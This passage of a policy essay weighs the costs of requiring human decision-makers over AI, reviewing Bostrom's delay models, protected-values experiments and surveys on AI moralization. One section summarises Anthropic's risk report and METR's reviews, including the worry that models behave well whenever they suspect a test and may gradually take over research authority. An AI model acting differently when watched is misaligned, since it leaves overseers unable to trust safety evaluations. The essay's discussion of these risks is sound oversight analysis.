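The 97% figure is a result about averages, and few people would want to act on it. At that risk, almost all the expected years come from a 3% chance of an extremely long life. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and adds models that allow for such caution. Other models allow for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In most of these models, the best delay is a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves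 slowly. Giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor generally shortens the best delay, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

Applying the break-even formula to different kinds of delay gives very different results.

| What people forbid or delay | Deaths a year | Fall in the chance of catastrophe needed to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in the five places the clinicians' letter names, at 5% of driving | 96 | 12 in a billion |
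| Driverless cars throughout the United States, at 100% of driving | 30,000 | 4 in a million |
| Superintelligence, if it would prevent every death worldwide | 62 million | 8 in 1,000 |

The last row rests on a very generous assumption about superintelligence. Even so, a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points, which is at least conceivable for a year of intensive safety research. Bostrom's models require a larger reduction, partly because they assume everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. The actual average today is about 1 in 130, since many people are young, so the models probably overstate the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three.

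Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. In earlier work, he found that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. He warns in the 2026 paper that its results do not by themselves imply any particular policy. A patient who chooses surgery risks only one life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everybody.

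The paper gives little support for removing people from the largest decisions. For many of its scenarios, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers test the finished system. He stresses that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, so someone has to keep the power to refuse deployment.

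### How little outsiders can confirm

The case for keeping that power would be weaker if researchers could show that the most capable models were aligned, meaning that the models reliably pursue the goals people intend. Researchers can't yet show this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four narrower claims, two of which are worded only as "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. But Anthropic also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could make several pieces of evidence misleading at once. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this danger from "very low" to "low", according to the blog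 post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined that rating in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the models' limited abilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason will weaken as models improve.

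The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of that evidence.

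The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that the risk is hard to bound even a few months ahead. If specialists can say only that the risk is "low", nobody can tell whether a taxi law changes it by 4 in a million.

These findings concern general-purpose models and have almost no bearing on Waymo's driving software. They are more relevant to hospitals and government offices that use such models, and most relevant to the companies that build them.

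### Single tasks and whole institutions

The dangers to society mostly come from losing authority over institutions, while most human-decision requirements protect authority over single tasks, such as braking a car, reading a scan or approving a clear benefits claim. Authority over an institution means deciding which machines may do those tasks, what counts as a harmful result, and when to switch the machines off. A country could let machines do all the driving and still keep all of those powers. It could also lose them while requiring a human signature on each benefits decision, if the officials who signed could not reject the software or change the rules.

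Keeping human authority over institutions leads to far fewer deaths than keeping human drivers. If driverless cars saved 96 people a year in the five places in the table, suspending all the cars for a month after a serious fault would lead to about eight more deaths, compared with 96 more every year if human drivers were kept permanently.

Formal authority to switch a system off is not enough, though. Michigan's officials could have shut down MiDAS at any time, but they let it produce false accusations for almost two years. People outside an agency need to see the system's error rates and be able to force a change, and the agency needs enough trained staff to work without it.

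The distinction is hardest to maintain inside AI companies, because their ordinary work is building AI. An engineer who lets a model write some code has handed over a task. If models come to choose the experiments, train their successors and judge whether those successors are safe, the company has also handed over much of its authority, perhaps without deciding to. Anthropic's risk report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though a person can still overrule it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. At these companies, requiring people to decide which models to train and release would protect far more than requiring people to drive taxis.

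## Do protected values give way when people see what they cost?

Some people say that certain decisions must stay with humans whatever the consequences. They may mean it, or they may never have considered how many people could die as a result. Seeing a count of deaths might change their minds, but only in the second case. Psychologists have tested how firmly people hold other values they say they would never trade, such as protecting old-growth forests or keeping human organs off the market. Usually some people gave way and many did not, and the results depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.

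### Asking people to imagine a benefit

Baron and Leshner ran seven small experiments on protected values, the things a person says we must never give up for any benefit. In the first, Leshner interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 situations, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or building a public water system with pipes containing lead. In 57% of their answers, the students said no benefit could be great enough to make the situation acceptable. The figure ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river.

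Leshner then asked the students to think of a benefit that would justify each act they had ruled out. They thought of one for 53% of those answers but withdrew only about 10% of them, so they usually kept the rule even when they could think of an exception. Leshner also asked what they would do if two of their protected values conflicted. The most common replies were that human life must always come first and that they would do whatever caused the least damage.

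Someone who can imagine an exception to a rule might still keep the rule because they think the exception never arises in practice, or because they think people can't reliably recognise it. Baron and Leshner included both explanations in a checklist they gave to 50 people online in their second experiment. Only 7% of answers included the first explanation, and 9% included the second, which is the reason utilitarian philosophers give for rules without exceptions. In 38% of answers, people said they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. They would allow the act to save a human life in 30% of cases, and for economic benefits in 11%.

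The third experiment combined the checklist with the challenge to think of exceptions. Its 44 participants found an exception for 34% of their protected answers. They dropped the protection 40% of the time when they found one and 5% of the time when they didn't. At those rates, about ten of every 57 protected answers should have lost their protection. But the overall share of protected answers fell only from 57% to 54%, which could be chance, so about seven in every 100 answers must have changed from unprotected to protected. People who think again can become stricter, or they may just answer a little differently each time.

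The 40% also doesn't prove that thinking of an exception changes minds, because people who already half-doubted a rule would find exceptions more easily. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Leshner addressed this by challenging 63 people on all, half or none of eight issues. Among those challenged on half, protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on the challenged issues and stayed level on the others (46% before, 47% after). So the challenge had an effect, but only on the issues people had just thought about.

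People in this experiment considered exceptions to 51 protected answers. They could think of no exception to 18, gave up 17, and kept the other 16 despite having thought of an exception. Most of the exceptions traded some of a value for more of the same value, such as some lives for more lives, perhaps because earlier questions had suggested such trades.

One of those questions described a vaccine that would save 1,000 children but kill some others, and asked how many deaths would be too many. After the challenge, people accepted slightly more harm across all such questions, equivalent to going from 450 deaths to 475 to save 1,000. Baron and Leshner tested for a change in one direction only, and the result is borderline on the more usual two-sided test.

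### Conflicts, small harms and small risks

In the fifth experiment, 52 people imagined they were President and had to choose which programme to cut from pairs such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. In some pairs both programmes were protected, and in others neither was. The 32 people who had enough pairs of each type were about as willing to put one programme first in the protected pairs (53%) as in the others (57%). In two thirds of the protected pairs, they thought neither cut would be immoral.

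That result is encouraging for anyone hoping to present a human-decision requirement as a choice between human authority and human life. But people said that "choices like this can always be avoided" about 23% of the protected pairs, compared with 12% of the others. People can easily keep both values by denying that they conflict. Baron and Leshner also used a loose definition of a protected value here that included worries about a slippery slope, so some of these values may not have been very firm.

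The last two experiments tested whether people treat a protected value as infinitely important. If losing something is infinitely bad, then a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it is infinitely bad too, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. For example, if officials apply a policy ten million times, and each use carries a one-in-ten-million risk, they should expect one loss.

In the sixth experiment, 49 people acted as regulators deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. Some said that a particular harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant, was acceptable only if there was no chance of it. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, these people approved the wheat 43% of the time. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it 7.5% of the time. People without a protected value approved it 86% and 34% of the time,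 respectively. By definition, a protected value shouldn't depend on the benefit, but people gave a protected answer in 30% of cases when the wheat would help American farmers and in 19% when it would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

People might treat a one-in-ten-million chance as zero, so in the seventh experiment Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm as well, from one occurrence to 125. On issues where people had a protected value, they were still more willing to accept a small harm than a large one. People also accepted harm to a protected value more often when they judged specific cases first (36% of the time) than when they first said which values they would never compromise (18%). They may have wanted to be consistent with a principle they had just declared.

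Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems about half right. Even when harm was least likely and the benefit was certain, people with a protected value still refused the wheat, or were unsure, 57% of the time. In the other experiments, most protected answers did not change. Baron and Leshner suggest that combining all their methods might overcome most protected values, but they did not test this.

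The experiments also differ from a public campaign in important ways. None had more than 63 participants, most of them students, and the main comparisons in the fifth and seventh used only about 30 people. Participants completed everything in one sitting, so nobody knows whether those who gave way still felt the same a week later. The instructions hinted that some protected answers might be mistaken, and a few people may have changed theirs to please the researchers. Most importantly, the researchers asked people to imagine a benefit rather than showing them a grieving family or a table of deaths. Real victims might move people more than imagined benefits do, but people can also dispute a real statistic in ways they can't dispute their own example.

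### When firm values make people more flexible

Some of the rigidity people show in this research may come from the questions they are asked. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin tested this in a 2007 paper, *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* They told 74 undergraduates about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save all 20 but wipe out some other species downstream.

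Half the students got the kind of question Baron used. They read that opening the dam would kill two species, then gave the largest number of extinctions they would accept. The other half answered five yes-or-no questions in a row about whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Each group also answered questions in the same format about a famine and a forest, and said which values they would never trade.

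When students had to name a number, those with more protected values accepted less harm (a correlation of −0.57). When they answered the series of questions, those with more protected values accepted more harm (+0.38). The second result is understandable, since a student who cares deeply about fish has a strong reason to save 20 species even if ten others are lost. Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a number makes people focus on whether to do any harm at all, whereas a series of questions leads them to assume some trade and focus on getting the best result. They compare this to a family heirloom. The owner may refuse to sell it at any price, but once they decide to sell, the same attachment is a reason to get the best price.

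Only 37 students answered each version, so the correlations are rough estimates, and the effect was not reliable for the famine. Baron has also objected that a student who answers yes or no to all five questions may be ignoring the numbers. But the first half of the study reproduced Baron's earlier result, which makes the reversal in the second half harder to dismiss. In 2003, Connolly and Reb had already used a series of questions about vaccination and found no omission bias. A pollster could probably make the same public look rigid or flexible about driverless cars by choosing between the two formats.

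### A child against money, and a child against a child

Observers react very differently when a life is traded off against money than when it is traded off against another life. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people versions of the story about Johnny's liver transplant, in which a hospital administrator weighs the boy's life against either a million dollars or another child's life. The researchers also varied the decision and how quickly the administrator made it. The table shows how much outrage each version provoked, on a scale from 1 to 7.

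| Choice | Decision | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money | Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money | Kept the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another child | Saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another child | Saved the other child | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of an administrator who agonised over which of two children should get a liver, but worse of one who agonised over choosing between a child and money, even if the child got the liver in the end. Tetlock and colleagues' explanation is that weighing a sacred value against money is itself an offence, and a worse one the longer it goes on. Reading about the choice between the child and money also made people more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, as if to make up for having thought about it.

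In a separate experiment with student political activists, buying and selling things like votes, organs and adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. So a value that most of a society holds sacred can be an ordinary preference to some of its members.

The hospital result comes from one experiment and would be worth replicating directly. The experiment measured anger at someone else's decision, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about what a child's life is worth. But it suggests that officials will lose sympathy if they talk about spending months weighing deaths against budgets, and may gain it if they talk about spending months weighing some deaths against others.

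### Redescribing the choice

The hospital's million dollars would have bought equipment and helped recruit doctors, which might have saved other patients. An administrator who said so would turn the taboo trade-off into a tragic one without changing any of the facts. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, writes that people "often acquiesce" when someone presents the violation of a sacred value as a tragic or routine trade-off.

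Organ sales are the main example. In research that Tetlock and colleagues describe, people qualified their opposition if researchers could convince them that sales would save lives otherwise lost to the organ shortage, that poor patients would get help to buy organs, and that poor people would not have to sell theirs out of desperation.

Most people who opposed markets for organs and for adoption still opposed them when asked to suppose that their objections had been met. This finding comes from Tetlock's (2000) chapter in *Coping With Trade-Offs*, as summarised by the economist Bryan Caplan in the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*. At first, about 90% of people opposed these markets. Their main objections were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers,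 that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. 60% remained opposed under these conditions.

Caplan's wording leaves open whether that is 60% of everybody or of the original opponents. If it means everybody, opposition fell from 90% to 60%, so a third of the opponents gave way. If it means the opponents, 40% of them gave way and 54% of the whole group still objected. Either way, a majority still rejected the markets. Some of them may have had an unstated moral objection. Others may not have believed the premise that everyone has a high guaranteed income, so their original objection wasn't really answered.

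Explaining a trade-off openly can also hurt the person who explains it. The same chapter tested how people judged politicians who gave different kinds of arguments about abortion. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, the more fully politicians acknowledged the difficulty of the choice, the less their own side trusted them, and they gained hardly any approval from the other side. Only people who were deeply torn preferred the complicated answer. A legislator who described a human-decision requirement as a painful choice between two important values might therefore lose votes, even if the description was right.

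In *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) point out that most of this research used low stakes. They argue that deference to sacred values has to decline as the stakes rise, because people can't commit unlimited resources to every cause. This is convincing when a government has to pay for the value out of a budget, since the money eventually runs out, but less so when the harm falls on statistical victims. A ban on organ sales can lead to deaths every year without anyone in government having to find money for it, so nothing forces the public to reconsider the ban.

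### Telling people about the deaths

Opponents of paying organ donors often accept that payment might help patients who would otherwise die waiting, but they reject it anyway. This makes the debate over organ payment a close parallel to the argument that insisting on human decision-makers leads to more deaths. In the United States in the early 2010s, more than 120,000 people were waiting for a transplant, and every year over 10,000 died or became too sick to have one.

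Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Sacred Values?*, tested whether facts like these change people's opinions. They recruited 3,417 Americans online and gave some of them about 500 words to read on the shortage, including the lives lost, and on several remedies, including regulated payment. Others read nothing or read about the flu.

People may hide opinions they think others would find shocking, so Elias and colleagues never asked for them directly. Some participants saw a list of four harmless statements, and others saw the same list plus a fifth statement in favour of regulated payments. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with. If the average is 2 for the short list and 2.53 for the long one, then about 53% of people must support payment.

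Support for payment was 52.6% among people who had not read about the shortage and 72.8% among those who had. The margin of error on this 20-point difference runs from about 8 to 33 points, but even 8 points is a large effect for a text that takes a few minutes to read. If nobody turned against payment, the text persuaded about 43% of those who would otherwise not have supported it. (The paper gives 38.5%, apparently because it divides by the supporters instead.) Men and women responded about equally, and religious people only slightly less than others. The flu text had no effect, so merely reading something carefully does not explain the change.

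The text gave both the number of deaths and evidence that payment would prevent them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Someone who learned only that thousands of patients die each year might have concluded that hospitals should promote donation better. The share of people who support payment after reading only about the deaths could be much lower than 72.8%.

The same approach failed on two other subjects. Elias and colleagues told people about research in which sexual violence and some infections fell after a state legalised indoor prostitution. Overall support, already above 60%, did not change significantly, because men became more favourable and women less. Another text suggested that legal slavery contracts might improve life for people who are already slaves in practice. Only about 5% supported such contracts, and the text made no significant difference overall.

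Four years later, in *Paying for Kidneys?*, the same economists (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) surveyed 2,666 Americans on whether they would support paying kidney donors if it produced various increases in transplants. About 18% would switch from opposing payment to supporting it if the increase was large enough. According to a Johns Hopkins University summary quoted by Econlib, 46% supported payment whether or not it greatly increased supply, and 21% opposed it regardless. It isn't clear whether that means 21% of everyone surveyed or 21% of opponents, which would be about 11% of everyone. Either way, unconditional opponents did not greatly outnumber the people whom a large enough increase would persuade.

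Those answers seem to reflect real convictions. The researchers also had participants decide, with money to gain or lose, whether the team would donate to a foundation that favours compensating donors. According to the Cato Institute, people who opposed payment regardless of the gains were less likely to choose the donation, and people who had switched were more likely to. People who judge acts by moral rules rather than results were also more likely to oppose payment regardless of the gains.

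Participants also cared about the form of payment. They especially disliked having patients pay donors directly, which they considered unfair. Tetlock's participants had likewise worried that the rich would get the organs. Some apparent refusals to trade may therefore be objections to one particular design. A public scheme that gave organs to the sickest patients first could satisfy many of these people without asking them to give up any principle.

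### Offers that harden opposition

Offering people money for a sacred value can make them more hostile. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals that required their side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among people who saw the issue as sacred, adding a material benefit increased anger and support for violence. They reacted better when the other side also made a painful symbolic concession.

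*What Sustains Wars*, a later review that draws on behavioural and brain studies of committed fighters, likewise warns that trying to buy off extremists could backfire. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* adds that sacred values tend to be very stable, and that social exclusion can make people who identify strongly with a group more extreme in its defence. If the same is true in milder disputes, calling opponents irrational or accusing them of murder will probably make them less willing to reconsider.

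But most people in a conflict are not devoted fighters. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate parts of a peace agreement. Of 256 possible deals, both groups preferred 55 to the existing situation. The favourites included practical benefits, such as freedom of movement for everyone, and unrestricted access to holy sites. Evidently, most of a public can be willing to accept some deals even when a minority would reject them all.

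In the same conflict, information about costs has worked when it appealed to another cherished value. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that non-religious Israelis could change their attitudes when told that continued conflict would threaten Israel's democracy. Losses were also more persuasive than gains. The democracy result fits Tetlock's account, since the threat sets one sacred value against another, rather than against money as a payment does.

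Information can backfire even when no money is offered. Elias and colleagues cite research in which evidence that a vaccine was safe made some sceptics less willing to have it, even though they trusted the evidence. The women who became less supportive of legal prostitution may have reacted similarly, perhaps because the text made them think longer about something they found repugnant.

These findings give more reason not to cite the trillion-dollar cost in the clinicians' letter than not to cite the deaths, although no experiment described here compared the two directly.

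### How many objectors gave way

The studies report their results in different ways, but most of them allow a rough estimate of the share of objectors who gave way.

| Study | What the researchers did | Objectors who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Leshner, first experiment | Asked for exceptions in an interview | About 10% |
| Baron and Leshner, third experiment | Asked for real-world exceptions online | About 5%, after subtracting answers that became stricter |
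| Baron and Leshner, fourth experiment | Asked for exceptions to some issues | 29% on those issues, none on the others |
| Tetlock, organ and adoption markets | Supposed that the main objections no longer applied | 33% or 40% |
| Elias and colleagues, organ payments | Described the shortage and possible remedies | About 43% |
| Elias and colleagues, kidney payments | Offered larger and larger gains in transplants | About a third |

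The higher figures come from studies in which many of the objectors probably never held a protected value. Someone who says in a survey that they don't support paying organ donors may just have a mild opinion, which facts can change more easily. Baron and Leshner counted only people who had said that no benefit could justify the act they opposed, and fewer of them gave way.

A reasonable estimate is that between a twentieth and a third of people with a declared protected value will give it up when they think about what is lost by keeping it. The share will probably be near the top of that range if keeping the value means sacrificing another they hold sacred, if the proposal answers their worries about fairness, and if nobody has first asked them to declare a principle. It will be lower, and some people will become more opposed, if the loss is described in terms of money. Those who give way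 will usually do so only on the issue they have thought about, so a person who agrees to pay kidney donors hasn't also agreed to a market in babies.

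## Is the demand for human decision-makers a protected value?

People who refuse to trade away forests or human organs may be willing to trade away human authority. Voters who want human drivers because driverless cars seem dangerous would be expected to change their minds once the cars prove safe, but those who object to machines making the decisions at all would not. Researchers tried to distinguish these groups in two recent American survey studies, which seem to reach opposite conclusions.

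### Opponents who say they would not change their minds

De Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, first analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies that many people reject on principle. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But headlines show how editors write about AI, and editors may use moral words because of a scandal or to attract readers.

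Surveys are better evidence of what the public thinks. De Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Outright opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. To test whether these objections depended on consequences, the researchers asked opponents if they would keep their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial, and most said they would. Most also gave two other answers typical of moral conviction, saying that a little of the use is as wrong as a lot and that it is wrong even where people accept it.

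An earlier version of the paper studied four uses of AI and reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for chatbots. The latest version has more surveys and reports the result for most opponents, without naming an exception. Of the four uses, legal AI is the closest to the decisions that requirements for a human decision-maker cover.

Most opponents of a use can still be a small part of the public. If 44% of people oppose a use and 60% of them would never change their minds, about 26% of the public objects regardless of the consequences. If 6% oppose it, with the same 60% immovable, the share is under 4%.

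People who condemned one use of AI, such as AI art, also tended to condemn others, such as legal AI and AI companions. In a statistical model, a single underlying attitude explained people's answers better than separate judgements about the risks and benefits of each use.

That result counts against the idea that these people are protecting human authority, because a program that paints pictures doesn't make decisions about people. If one attitude lies behind objections to AI art and to AI in the courts, many opponents are objecting to AI itself, and evidence that it makes better decisions wouldn't address their objection. Another possible explanation is that people answered similar questions about every use, and some people give strong answers to everything.

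The researchers then tested whether the attitude affected behaviour. They invited earlier participants back, after 75 days in one case and 573 in the other, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Each additional standard deviation in people's earlier moralization scores was associated with 42% less use of AI. If people with an average score used AI for 50 of every 100 pieces of work, people one standard deviation above the average would use it for 29, and people two above for about 17.

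The attitude evidently lasts, which single-session experiments can't show. It is less clear that it is absolute. Someone with an absolute objection would not use AI at all, but we can't tell from an average whether a few people refused completely or many cut back. Refusing also harmed only the person who refused, and someone might give up a small benefit for a principle but not let a stranger die for it.

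### Which jobs people would keep for humans

A survey published in October 2025 by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School covered far more kinds of work. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that 2,357 American adults each rated some of 940 occupations, first for AI as it was at the time and then for AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

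People still opposed automating another 12% of occupations, about 113, because they found it morally repugnant, according to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). That leaves about 30% that the public did not want to automate even with better and cheaper AI, but did not rule out on principle.

Friis and Riley measured repugnance on a 1-to-7 scale designed to capture the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. These are some of the highest and lowest scores.

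| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Some judges and officials are therefore near the top. Administrative law judges hear the disability appeals that applicants wait so long for, so anyone who wants to automate those hearings should expect moral opposition. Friis and Riley also found that people rejected AI fraud examiners even though AI could do the work. Whatever its source, that instinct seems sensible after Michigan's experience with automated fraud findings.

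Doctors and drivers appear at neither end of the list. The closest job to driving is transportation planner, but that is office work, so views about it are little evidence of who people think should drive. Views about therapists are a poor guide to views about doctors in general, because a patient may want sympathy from a therapist but care only about whether a radiologist finds the tumour.

The scores for single occupations are rough because each is based on only about 25 of the survey's 23,570 ratings. With the usual spread of answers on a seven-point scale, such a score could easily be wrong by half a point. The order of the top five is therefore unreliable, but the gap between hearing officers and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance.

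High scores can also have quite different causes. Athletes and disability hearing officers, for example, score almost the same. People watch sport to see humans compete, so a machine that outran every athlete would spoil the race, whereas a disability applicant mainly wants the right decision.

Some ratings may also reflect sympathy for workers who would lose their jobs. The occupations that people wanted to protect tend to pay more and employ more White workers and women. Friis and Riley warn that the resistance could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality, even as it shields some women's jobs.

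### How both findings can be true

De Mello and colleagues found that most opponents of AI would not change their minds, while Friis and Riley found that most resistance fades when AI performs better. The findings differ mainly because the first is about people who already object and the second is about occupations.

Suppose 100 people consider automating one job. At first 40 support it, 30 are unsure and 30 oppose it. When they imagine AI that does the job better, 15 of the unsure people and 10 of the opponents switch to supporting it. A majority of 65 now supports automating the job, even though 20 of the 30 original opponents still oppose it.

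The choice of examples widens the gap. People are likely to have moral feelings about art, romance and the law, whereas a list of 940 occupations includes switchboard operators and conveyor operators. The questions differ too. De Mello and colleagues asked opponents whether they would abandon a view they had just stated, which people may be reluctant to do. Friis and Riley asked for a second rating of a different situation, so nobody had to admit being wrong.

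The single underlying attitude is also compatible with the wide range of scores. It can explain why some people are more hostile than others to every use of AI, even though the uses range from barely objectionable to repugnant. Similarly, strong students tend to do well in every examination, although some examinations are much harder than others.

For a legislator, the finding about occupations is the better guide to whether a majority would accept a change in the law. The finding about opponents better indicates how many people would still be angry after the change.

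### "Never", and a machine that kills

A survey of military AI offers a more direct check because the same people responded to both a principle and a case that breaks it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to destroying enemy units with no human involved. They also asked whether respondents agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7 for five of the countries.

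| Country | Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death alone | Approval of an AI defence system that destroys enemy units by itself |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

Average approval of the defence system was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. Respondents could have been split into two camps, but average agreement with the principle was above 6, so few can have rejected it. Many must have agreed with the principle and still given the system more than the lowest marks.

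People who held the principle more firmly approved less of this system, which was the least popular of the six uses in every country. But belief in AI's general benefits was about four times as strongly related to approval. Across all six uses, the principle made almost no difference to approval.

People also found the principle easier to judge than the defence system. Of 1,000 Americans, 928 gave an opinion on whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions alone, but only 779 could say how appropriate the system was.

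People who gave both answers were not necessarily hypocrites. Some may have thought that a system is under human control if soldiers install it and switch it on. The question also described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more principled opposition. Still, the results suggest that strong agreement with a statement containing the word "never" does not reliably predict what people will say about particular cases.

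Other research on weapons asks about outcomes directly. It is the closest parallel to the argument that insisting on human decision-makers leads to more deaths, because the potential benefit is also fewer deaths. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, used two national surveys and found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common in the United States, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially how well the weapons protected civilians. In an experiment with a large sample of Americans, *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that people's views depended significantly on whether they thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones.

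Critics think such experiments steer participants' answers. *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) objected that an earlier experiment by Horowitz led people to think only about usefulness, not morality. On this view, the experiment measured when people will depart from their moral concerns, but not the concerns themselves. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* adds that American experiments often use "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

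Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to find out what people think is morally right. They matter less for predicting how people would respond to a campaign about deaths, because such a campaign would also steer them towards thinking about results. For that purpose, an experiment that shows when people depart from a principle measures the right thing.

### What an answer on a survey proves

When someone tells a researcher that no benefit could justify a machine judge, the statement is weak evidence of a protected value, because the person gives up nothing by making it. They might hold a value they would keep even if it meant great sacrifice, or they might just strongly dislike the idea. They might also be guessing what society expects, since people often answer for others as well as themselves.

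Accepting a machine on a questionnaire takes as little commitment as rejecting one. Friis and Riley's participants only had to imagine a machine that did a job better, and some who accepted it might object if their own office installed one. The rise from 30% to 58% of occupations could therefore overstate how much acceptance would grow if machines performed better.

A second problem is distrust. The question about consequences asks people to suppose that AI has proved safe and beneficial, but they may doubt that any such proof would be honest. Suppose agencies announce ten systems that they say make fewer mistakes than officials. Four do, and each prevents 100 wrong decisions. The other six each cause 200 extra wrong decisions. Accepting all ten would lead to 800 more wrong decisions than refusing them all. A person who expects this pattern has good reason to refuse every system until someone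 independent can separate the good ones from the bad.

Someone who distrusts the government's assurances about an automated system may well tick "never" on a questionnaire that doesn't offer the option "not on the government's word". After Robodebt, an Australian welfare recipient could reasonably give this answer about automated debts. The objection would look insensitive to consequences, even though it rests entirely on them and trustworthy testing could remove it.

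But distrust probably doesn't explain most such answers. Baron and Leshner's participants seldom said they protected other values because people can't reliably recognise the exceptions, a reason related to distrust.

De Mello and colleagues instead suspect that people feel an objection first and find practical reasons for it afterwards. They found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. In their summary, they write that an opponent who offers three reasons, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably expressing a feeling rather than reasoning.

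The demand for human decision-makers is sometimes a protected value, but people can also have good practical reasons for it. A worker whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud could complain that the software was usually wrong, that no employee had looked at the case, and that the penalty was four times the benefits. None of these complaints is a rationalisation. To show that the demand is a protected value, researchers would need to show that opponents of automated decisions still object after accepting that each practical worry has been met. A hypothetical question can't establish that they have accepted this.

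In the follow-up essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, lead researcher Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that rejecting AI on principle could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what is known about AI. Surveys can show how many people hold a principle and how firmly, but not whether it is right.

### Making refusal cost something

A better test would measure how large an improvement people demand and make them pay for refusing. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a design registered in May, describes such an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. Each person considers either AI judges or autonomous weapons. Half consider a system that acts alone, and half consider one in which a human authorises or can override each decision.

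Participants first choose between people and AI when both perform equally well. They then choose again when the AI is 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% better, and anyone who still refuses the AI sees improvements of up to 100%. When the choice is about judges, the improvement may be in public safety, equal treatment or cost. A person who refuses the AI at every step is a "never-switcher".

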